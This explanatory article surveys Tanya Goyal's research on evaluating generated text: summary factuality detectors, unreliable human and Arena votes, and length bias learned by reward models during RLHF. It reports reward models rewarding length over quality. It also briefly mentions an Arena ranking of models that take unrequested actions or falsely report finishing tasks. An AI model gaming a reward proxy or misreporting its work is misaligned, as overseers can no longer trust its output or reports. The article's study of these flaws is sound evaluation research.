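# Tanya Goyal on evaluating LLM judges and flaws in human preference data

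## Who is Tanya Goyal, and what did the early work on factual errors show?

Tanya Goyal is an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University who studies how to evaluate the text that language models write. For a long time, this was a technical concern of people who built summarization and translation systems. It became a wider concern when developers began to train models on judgements of their answers, because the models also learn the mistakes in those judgements. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, argue that the design of the reward largely determines how well such training works. They add that the relationship between reward design and problems such as evaluation bias and hallucination (the invention of unsupported facts) "remains poorly understood".

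Goyal earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computing at the Indian Institute of Technology, Guwahati, in 2015, then spent two years at Adobe Research in India, building predictive models for commercial products. Goyal then did a PhD at the University of Texas at Austin under Greg Durrett, who co-wrote most of the papers discussed below. The dissertation, on fine-grained evaluation of text summaries, won the department's Bert Kay Dissertation Award in 2023. After a postdoctoral year at Princeton, Goyal started at Cornell in July 2024. Goyal's interest in unreliable judges predates the work on language models. A 2018 paper with Matthew Lease and others used crowd workers' on-screen behaviour to estimate how far to trust their labels.

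Goyal's homepage lists three current interests: reliable evaluation frameworks for large language models, the models' factuality, and how training data and alignment strategies shape their behaviour. Since July 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded her work on evaluation through a project called *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models*. NSF awarded Goyal, at Cornell, $300,000 over three years and made a partner award to Durrett in Texas. According to the project's abstract, an answer can be factual, informative and safe and still fail its user, for instance through "lack of detail in a list". The project is to draw up a taxonomy of such failings and build models that score answers for them. According to a fuller version of the abstract, the project will also use these models to improve answers, and will release the models openly.

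### How judgements become training

The raw material is preference data: records of which of two answers to the same prompt a judge, usually a person, thought better. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

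If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The records don't include the reasons for those choices, so the reward model learns whatever tends to distinguish the chosen texts from the rejected ones. A later study by Prasann Singhal, Goyal and others found that this can be something as trivial as length.

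Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Developers first train the language model to imitate example answers, producing a supervised fine-tuned model. This model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats many times. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each change.

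There is an obvious danger in this. A reward model's scores are dependable only for text that resembles its training data, and a language model under pressure to score highly may drift towards text that does not. Developers therefore charge for drift. For each answer, the quantity to maximise is

score − β × log(p_now / p_start)

where p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the answer, and β sets the price. An answer that has become far more likely than it was at the start has to earn a correspondingly higher score.

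Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log(p_now / p_start) and trains the language model directly on the preference data. Every language model is therefore also an implicit reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain why it is a poor one.

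Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also prompt large language models to score answers or pick the better of two. A model in this role is called an LLM judge, and the share of comparisons that a system's answers win is its win rate. Testing the judge is called meta-evaluation, and researchers mostly do it by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. LLMBar, by Zhiyuan Zeng, Goyal and others, is a test set for this. Reward models need testing too, and they can be held to standards other than agreement with people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, 2026) also measures how a reward model's result on the test relates to its usefulness in training with PPO.

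### Checking a sentence link by link

Goyal's work on evaluation began with a narrower problem, factual errors in news summaries. Around 2020, summarization systems wrote fluent sentences but regularly got the facts wrong. Researchers judged summaries by their faithfulness, meaning whether the source text supported everything in them, though papers of the time mostly called this "factuality". Under this standard, a true statement could still count as an error if it was missing from the article.

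One way to catch such errors was to use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. These models make one prediction for a whole sentence, so they don't show which part is wrong. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) proposed testing entailment separately for each grammatical dependency, a link that a parser draws between a word and the word it depends on.

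A news report that appears as an example in Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, shows what this buys. Apple is in an Australian court over its new iPad, and an Apple lawyer says that Apple had never claimed the device would work fully on the local 4G network. Suppose a system summarizes: "The Apple lawyer never claimed the device would work." The main links in that sentence are these:

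- *Apple* and *lawyer* (whose lawyer): supported
- *lawyer* and *claimed* (who did the claiming): not supported, since the article is about what the company claimed
- *never* and *claimed*: supported
- *claimed* and *work* (the content of the claim): supported
- *device* and *work*: supported

Every word in the summary appears in the article, so a search for new words would not find the error. The link-by-link check traces the error to one place.

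The detector is ELECTRA, a small pre-trained language model with 110 million parameters. It reads the source and the summary together. For each link, a classifier uses the model's internal representations of the two words and of their grammatical relation to estimate the probability that the source supports the link. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. For illustration, if the four sound links above each got 0.95 and the bad one got 0.10, the sentence would score 0.78. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfaithful if even one link is unsupported. That definition favors using the lowest probability as the score, but they found that choice very unstable. An average is good enough for choosing between two summaries, but it is awkward for a yes-or-no verdict because one bad link barely lowers the score of a long sentence.

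People find it hard to label individual dependencies, so Goyal and Durrett produced the training labels automatically. They had a paraphrasing model write ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences and assumed that the lowest-ranked versions contained the mistakes. They labelled a dependency as supported if it also occurred in the original sentence or in a trusted paraphrase. They labelled new dependencies in the lowest-ranked versions as unsupported, but left them unlabelled if the model's top-ranked version also had them. This gave 520,000 labelled dependencies. When the two researchers labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand, the automatic labels agreed with theirs 82% of the time.

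The main test used 373 pairs of summary sentences, one right and one wrong in each pair. The detector scored the right one higher in 83.6% of pairs, against 83.9% for human judges in an earlier study. A rival method that generates questions about the summary and compares the answers got 72.1%, below the 74.8% from simply counting how many of the summary's links also occur in the source. But the best ordinary entailment model reached 82.0%, only six pairs behind the detector, and the two models tied at 79% on a similar test with paraphrases. A like-for-like comparison supports the method better. Goyal and Durrett trained a sentence-level and a link-level model on the same amount of data from the same source, and did this with two different sources. Both times, the link-level model did about ten points better on summaries.

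The method checks only what is in the summary, so it can't detect omissions, a limitation that matters for the later research. In Goyal and Durrett's example, the source reads "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the output is just "In the morning." The output scores high because the source supports every link in it, even though it leaves out what he does.

### Invented errors and real ones

Training a detector requires examples of errors, and the easy way to get them is to create them. Researchers would take a correct summary and swap a name or a number, change a pronoun, or insert a "not". The 2021 paper examined whether these artificial errors resemble the ones that summarization systems make.

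To find out, Goyal and Durrett classified the errors in real summaries by hand. They separated mistakes that garble material in the article from mistakes that add material not found there, and noted whether the fault lay in a name or number, an event, or another noun phrase. The results differed sharply between the two standard news datasets. XSum consists of BBC articles whose opening sentence serves as the summary, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article. Systems trained on XSum learned to add facts too, and additions made up 60% of the errors of BART, then a leading model. On CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay close to the article, only 14% of summaries had an error, and most of those errors came from compressing or merging sentences. For example, one system put two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were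 in hospital after a trip there, a kind of mistake that swapping names at random does not produce.

The mismatch showed up in the detectors. Models trained on artificial errors identified more than 90% of new artificial errors correctly. On real CNN/Daily Mail summaries the best of them managed 76.7%, where guessing gives 50%. On real XSum summaries they got between 50.9% and 54.2%, which is close to worthless. Goyal and Durrett then trained the same kinds of detector on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. The results depended on how much of that detail the detector used:

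| Training signal on XSum | Accuracy on real errors |
|---|---|
| Artificial errors, tens of thousands of examples | 50.9–54.2% |
| Human labels, one verdict per summary | 65.6% |
| Human labels, one verdict per summary, with a model that must find a faulty link | 70.9% |
| Human labels on individual words | 78.7% |

Detectors trained on 2,000 carefully labelled summaries outperformed those trained on a far larger synthetic set, and marking where an error occurred worked better than only marking that a summary contained one. However, the 500 test summaries came from the same labelling effort as the training summaries, which can raise a detector's score. The gain was also limited to the kinds of errors the detectors were trained on. When Goyal and Durrett applied the XSum detectors to CNN/Daily Mail, the best one's score fell to 55.9%.

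The paper ends with an experiment that comes close to training on feedback. XSum's reference summaries are full of unsupported statements; an earlier study found such problems in about 75% of them. Goyal and Durrett ran their detector over the training data and had the summarizer skip every word marked as unsupported, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate those words. The share of generated summaries in which the detector found an error fell from 74.0% to 61.4%. That drop is weak evidence on its own, because the same detector was used to clean the data and evaluate the result. Seven people also judged summaries of 50 articles, and the average share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. This small sample also points to an improvement, though more than half of the verdicts were still negative.

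### When the detectors themselves were put to the test

By 2022 the most widely used detectors relied on question answering. Such a detector picks a phrase from the summary, generates a question that the phrase answers, and has a second model answer the question from the article. If the answers match, the phrase counts as supported, and the summary's score is the average over all phrases. Because these detectors check one phrase at a time, many researchers assumed that they also showed where the errors were. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) were the first to check this systematically. In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, they compared two leading detectors with phrase-level human labels.

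As a baseline, they used a simple exact-match rule that counts a word as supported if it appears in the article. This rule located errors better than both question-answering detectors on all three test sets. On one of those sets, the detectors had clearly beaten the rule at judging whole summaries, so a detector could judge summaries well while doing poorly at locating the errors in them.

The cause is that the detector's questions can contain errors from the summary. Suppose a summary says that someone has collected matchbox labels for the past 15 years, and the article mentions the labels but no period of time. To test the phrase "matchbox labels", the detector generates a question about what the person has been collecting for 15 years. The article contains no answer, so the detector marks the correct phrase as an error. On one set of XSum summaries, QuestEval, one of the detectors, passed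 correct phrases 56.0% of the time when the question contained no errors from the summary and 30.5% of the time when the question contained an invented detail.

Shorter questions inherit less from the summary, but they can have more than one correct answer. "Where was there heavy rain?" is clear for a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the article also mentions Norfolk and Lincolnshire, and a model that gives those as the answer makes Cambridgeshire look wrong. To test whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 of them, in short, medium and long versions. No length did better than the automatic questions. Results improved only when the best question for each phrase was picked using the correct labels, which nobody has in practice.

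The authors conclude that designers should prefer entailment. Goyal and Durrett's own detector uses entailment, so a reader may want to discount the advice a little, though the comparison with exact matching does not depend on it. The study also left out errors outside noun phrases and names, about a quarter of the total. This was lenient towards the question-answering detectors, which never examine those errors.

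Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, examined whether the field's error detectors had been getting better. They pooled nine datasets of human-labelled summaries and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest group came from systems built before the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The newest came from BART, PEGASUS and T5, the strongest specialized summarizers of the time. The scores below are for CNN/Daily Mail and weight correct and faulty summaries equally, so guessing gives 50%.

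| Detector | Summaries from the oldest systems | Summaries from the newest systems |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv (sentence entailment) | 78.9% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3% | 66.2% |
| Goyal and Durrett's link-by-link detector | 69.7% | 59.4% |

The oldest systems made crude errors, such as repeating themselves, which newer detectors had become good at catching. About 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from these systems, so an average over all the summaries rewarded detectors for catching errors that current systems no longer made. The pattern was less clear on XSum, where the link-by-link detector did best on the newest systems, with 73.1%. The exact rankings deserve little weight, because they depend on how the cut-off between "faithful" and "unfaithful" is set for each detector. When Tang and colleagues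 used one cut-off per detector instead of one per dataset, QAFactEval's score rose from 61.6% to 67.8%, with a margin of about four points either way, which is still well below 80.3%.

All of these numbers are out of date. The summarizers are obsolete, and as early as 2022 Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Durrett found that the existing detectors could not reliably find errors in GPT-3's news summaries. The idea of judging a text piece by piece has outlasted the tools. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 split sentences from Wikipedia into separate claims, which people then checked against the cited web pages. By 2026 it is common for language models to do both steps, listing the claims in an answer and then checking each one against a source.

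While removing duplicates from the pooled data, Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries that one research team had labelled faithful and another unfaithful, and they had to settle these cases by hand. Agreement within teams ranged from 0.34 to 0.81 in the datasets that reported it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

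## How far can human judgements of generated text be trusted?

Disagreements like those between Tang and colleagues' labelling teams carry over into any test that uses human judgements as its standard. Those teams were judging only faithfulness, which is a fairly narrow question. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked people the much broader question of which summary they liked best.

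### Choosing between news summaries

The study compared three systems. GPT-3 wrote summaries given only an instruction to summarize the article in a certain number of sentences. BRIO, then the strongest system on the standard datasets, was trained to imitate the reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail or XSum. T0 also followed written instructions, but its training data included the standard summarization datasets. The test articles, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC, were published from March to June 2022, so they were unlikely to be in GPT-3's training data.

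For each outlet, 60 crowd workers judged five articles apiece, with three judges per article. They saw all three summaries, picked the best and the worst, and explained their choices. They could pick more than one if they saw no real difference. The researchers deliberately didn't define a good summary and told the judges to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. The majority verdicts were as follows.

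| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

The standard metrics gave nearly the opposite result. ROUGE, the most common one, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. On 500 articles from each standard dataset, BRIO beat GPT-3 by 31.4 to 24.7 on CNN and by 41.0 to 20.6 on XSum. Researchers at the time considered a five-point gap reliable. Goyal and colleagues also tried seven metrics that need no reference summary, and none of them matched the human ranking for both news styles. Goyal and Durrett's own link-by-link detector put GPT-3 last of four systems on CNN, although the researchers rarely found a factual error when they read GPT-3's summaries. Several of these metrics were trained on reference summaries as examples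 of correct ones, so they gave higher scores to systems that wrote in the same style. The metrics and the people judged different articles, but that probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

Length, a superficial feature, explained little of the human judges' preferences, although it strongly affects reward models' scores. GPT-3's summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's on average, but the correlation between extra length and extra votes was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. OpenAI may also have trained this version of GPT-3 on people's preferences between summaries, in which case it was trained for the kind of judgement used to evaluate it.

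The judges often disagreed about individual articles. All three agreed on GPT-3 as the best for fewer than 30% of them, and the runner-up got at least one "best" vote on more than 60%. An overall ranking of systems can still be reliable when individual verdicts aren't. Suppose each reader independently prefers system A with probability 0.6. Three readers will then all choose A for only 0.6³, or about 22%, of articles. But over 300 votes A would win 180 on average, and the chance that it fails to get a majority is below one in a thousand. This calculation depends on the readers' errors being independent. If most readers share a weakness, such as a liking for confident prose, collecting more votes won't correct it.

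### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena does this kind of averaging on a large scale. A visitor to the website types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores, and ranks the models by score. By October 2024 visitors had cast two million votes, and Google's chief scientist had pointed to the leaderboard as evidence of a new model's success. Researchers also use the leaderboard as the human standard when they check LLM judges, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) still does.

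Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked how badly poor votes could distort such a ranking. They distinguished three kinds of poor votes. Apathetic votes come from people who click at random because nothing rewards them for taking care. Adversarial votes come from people who want a particular model to rise in the ranking. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best with a question that has no clear answer.

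For the first two kinds, they took 55,000 votes that the Arena had released on 64 models, treated the votes as correct, and altered a share of them. They then tracked three models.

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% of votes cast for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

The random votes moved two of the three models by five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% random votes but rose five at 10%. This looks like chance reordering models with nearly equal scores. Random votes pull every match-up towards fifty-fifty, which narrows the gaps between models but doesn't systematically favour any of them. Chance also matters less as votes accumulate, and the live leaderboard had about 36 times as many votes as the released sample. The experiment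 therefore probably overstates how much careless visitors change the full ranking.

Adversarial votes are a more serious problem, because they all push the same way and don't cancel out. But 10% is a high share to assume for a busy site. Zhao and colleagues defend it by noting that the Arena shows new models more often, which gives a dishonest developer more chances to vote.

To study arbitrary votes, the researchers recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in language technology. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They compared answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", and judged thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement, corrected for chance, never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was below 0.10 in 15 of the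 20 combinations of criterion and model pair. The students agreed little more when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o than when comparing two closely matched models.

This undermines the usual way of catching careless voters, which is to look for people who disagree with everyone else. If four conscientious students agree this little, disagreement is not a reliable sign of carelessness. An attacker could also avoid detection by voting on open-ended prompts, where any vote looks plausible. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall model rankings implied by each user's votes, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about models. They also suggest asking voters for reasons and tracking on-screen behaviour, as Goyal's 2018 paper did.

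It is unclear how far this result applies to the real leaderboard. Nobody had measured how many visitors vote carelessly, so the 10% is hypothetical. The researchers treated the released votes as true, but some of those must already be bad. The three test models were an arbitrary choice, and none ranked near the top. The researchers also assumed little filtering in their simulations, although the Arena screens for bots and unusual voting patterns. They don't want to discard arbitrary votes. They argue that if the best models answer many everyday questions about equally well, a leaderboard should reflect that. It becomes a problem when most votes come from such questions and hide real differences between models on other questions.

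### What later studies found on the Arena

Removing a few votes can change which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model on top. In one Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. In those two votes, one GPT-4 version had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it overtook another GPT-4 version. The method looks for the worst case, so the result doesn't mean that removing two votes at random would change the leader. The top two models were also closely related and had almost equal scores. Rankings of NBA teams are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games would swap the top two teams.

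Rankings on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, were much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the winner. They suggest that the experts and the better questions explain the difference. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a shorter list may have wider gaps between models. Replacing people with LLM judges didn't make rankings consistently more robust. The paper also cites work by Rui Min and others in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top ranks significantly.

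Scores at the top of the rankings are still normally very close. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from a Chinese technology news site, the top three models in early September 2026 had 1507, 1505 and 1504 points, with margins of error of four or five points for the first two. A two-point lead means that the first model would win barely more than half of its contests with the second, so first place is weak evidence that a model is better.

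*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the Arena's rules rather than its voters. It reported that the Arena let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

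The large developers also received more data, which is useful for training. By the study's estimate, Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the Arena data, while 83 open-weight models shared just under 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and began the inquiry after noticing that visitors saw one of its models less often than rival models.

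LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the critics and promised improvements, but disputed some of the claims and defended the platform's integrity. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This gives a reason for the unequal exposure but does not remove the resulting advantage in training data.

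Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the matter, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It accuses voters of preferring answers that look impressive to ones that are correct. In one of its examples, the winning answer contained a made-up detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% figure is hard to interpret because even careful people often disagree on open-ended questions.

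People's standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The same voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after controlling for prompt type and website changes. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

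This is good evidence for asking people which answer is better instead of whether an answer is good enough. A label of "acceptable" from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024, so pooling them as training data mixes two standards. Chen and colleagues found that they could remove most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models judged in the same month. The relative votes were steady, but that doesn't show they are correct, because a taste for impressive-looking answers could be just as steady.

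According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and it sells detailed evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. It has also added a narrower ranking based on whether a model takes actions that nobody requested, credits statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports finishing a task.

### Checking one claim at a time

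*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which Goyal co-wrote, evaluated summaries of whole books by asking only whether each claim was faithful to the book. Reading a book to check a summary takes too long, and famous books are unsuitable because models have probably seen summaries of them in training. The researchers therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. Five language models summarized 26 of these books, nearly all novels, and GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims. The readers marked every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. This produced 3,158 judgements on 130 summaries and cost $5,200. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

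The readers were far more consistent than Zhao and colleagues' students. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books, who gave the same verdict on 91% of 115 claims, an agreement of 0.62 after correcting for chance. The students had also judged separate criteria, so narrowing the question isn't enough by itself to make judgements consistent. The readers probably agreed more because they could check most claims about a novel's plot against its text, whereas no text settles which of two essays on education has the better reasoning. They struggled with claims closer to that kind of question, such as those about a book's themes. The other 24 books had only one reader each, so no second reader checked their labels.

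| Summarizer | Claims judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% |

Claude 3 Opus could process most of the books whole, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral summarized short pieces and then merged the summaries. This difference may account for some of Claude's lead, though GPT-4 did as well with short pieces as GPT-4 Turbo did with very long ones.

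Among the 205 unfaithful claims that the researchers could analyse, the most common errors concerned the state of a character or relationship (38.6%) and events (31.5%). In one summary, for example, a father presses his son to join the family business, but in the novel he pays bribes to get the son his dream job. Half of the errors required indirect reasoning to refute because no single sentence in the book contradicted them.

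Checking a summary claim by claim can't detect what it leaves out, and neither could Goyal and Durrett's detector, so the readers also commented freely on each summary. They complained of important omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Claude also dwelt too much on the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries, which a ranking by faithfulness alone would also have missed.

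Since human checking costs $40 a summary, Kim and colleagues tried to automate it. They gave language models 723 claims about seven of the books. The readers had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful. A rater that called every claim faithful would be right 90% of the time but identify no unfaithful claims, so the researchers reported F1 for the unfaithful claims. This score combines the share of flagged claims that are actually unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

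| Rater and what it could read | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, claim only | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, passages quoted by the human readers | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.58 |

Without any text from the book, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.17, the same as it would by calling every claim unfaithful. The human readers' quotations helped surprisingly little, probably because a short passage full of pronouns is hard to understand without the rest of the book. Even with the whole book, neither model caught any of the few unfaithful claims in Claude 3 Opus's own summaries. These models date from early 2024, so their scores can't be carried over to 2026 models. They do show how a rater can seem reliable when most claims are true, since Claude 3 Opus scored 0.96 on the faithful ones. *One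 Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) later introduced NoCha, a benchmark that tests models directly on true and false claims about novels.

Breaking a judgement into parts doesn't always improve it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had deliberately produced the answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored answers against a rubric, a list of set criteria, and also chose the better of two answers. The choices recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. Single choices matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, so here too the reliability came from averaging. Because the study tested whether experts could recognise a generally better draft, it leaves open whether they would notice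 one false statement in an otherwise good one, which is the kind of error the readers in *FABLES* were paid to find.

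## What do models learn from human preference data?

Preference data doesn't record why people preferred an answer, so a reward model may learn a rule that has little to do with their reasons. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which Goyal co-wrote, examined how much of that rule is based on answer length. Researchers already knew that RLHF makes answers longer, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO.

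The experiments used PPO to train fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a small language model from 2023, on three datasets with different kinds of labels:

- WebGPT: 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions, labelled by people
- Stack: 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better
- RLCD: 40,000 pairs of chat replies, both written by a language model, which was prompted to make one of them worse

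After training, the average answer was longer on all three datasets, rising from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the trained model gave seven sentences, including the suggestion that some people may simply choose to stay in the same position.

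### How much of the gain is length

Reward scores also rose. To separate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

As an invented example, suppose short answers score 0 on average before training and 0.1 after it, while long answers go from 1.0 to 1.1. The starting model writes 90% short answers, so its average reward is 0.1. The trained model writes 90% long ones, so its average is 1.0. The total gain is 0.9, but the gain within each length bucket is only 0.1, so about 11% of the improvement is not due to length.

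Improvements unrelated to length made up 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's starting answers were already close to the maximum length, so the model had less to gain by writing more. The WebGPT figure is less reliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length buckets. When the researchers tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the WebGPT share rose to 15%, still a small part of the gain.

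These figures measure reward, and a longer answer can be better. On a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate, the starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options at length.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

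score = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the answer's content or the question. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's answers to 500 prompts per dataset.

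| Method | WebGPT: tokens, win rate | Stack: tokens, win rate | RLCD: tokens, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no charge for drift | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the first two rows are practically tied. The learned reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons but did no better than a formula that counts tokens.

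The table doesn't support the idea that the judges simply liked long answers, so something other than length must have improved. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO's, and won almost as often. The model also did better than the longest-of-eight method, whose answers were longer but didn't beat the starting model's at all. The same happened on RLCD.

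The authors hypothesize that the penalty for drifting from the starting model explains the improvement. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the starting model would rarely have written such text, so repetition incurs a large penalty. Adding relevant detail incurs a smaller one. Consistent with this, removing the penalty produced longer answers and fewer wins on WebGPT and RLCD, although it made no real difference on Stack. The paper doesn't test directly whether the answers became more detailed. Whatever the mechanism, a reward with no information about quality produced the usual improvement, so a higher win rate after PPO is poor evidence that the reward model had learned what people value.

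### Where the bias comes from

The preference data favours longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer matches 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet when a reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

The two sets of numbers are compatible. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer answers would be right just 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, but its scores would depend entirely on length. The correlation is high when the model has learned little besides length. PPO then makes the problem worse because it keeps optimizing for a higher score, however slight the original preference was.

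To see why the reward models learned little besides a preference for length, Singhal and colleagues tracked examples through five rounds of training. For each pair, they recorded how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's. For most pairs, this gap stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. In the few pairs with a large positive gap, people had usually preferred the longer answer, while they had usually preferred the shorter one in pairs with a large negative gap, where the model scored the rejected answer much higher. The researchers suspect that a small number of easy, length-biased examples dominate training. Disagreement among annotators may contribute, since inconsistent labels make subtler qualities harder to learn, but the study didn't measure this.

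Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were only slightly more accurate. DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. However, a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness slightly preferred shorter answers, and PPO with that model didn't lengthen them. Since refusals are often both short and harmless, this is good evidence that the direction of the bias comes from the preference data.

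### Attempts to remove it

Changing PPO helped only partly. The researchers tried a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model, a penalty for length, rescaled rewards, and leaving long answers out of the updates. Answers usually became shorter than with ordinary PPO but never as short as the starting model's, and several runs failed to improve the reward at all. On WebGPT, the model trained with rescaled rewards wrote 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, which shows that much of the extra text was useless.

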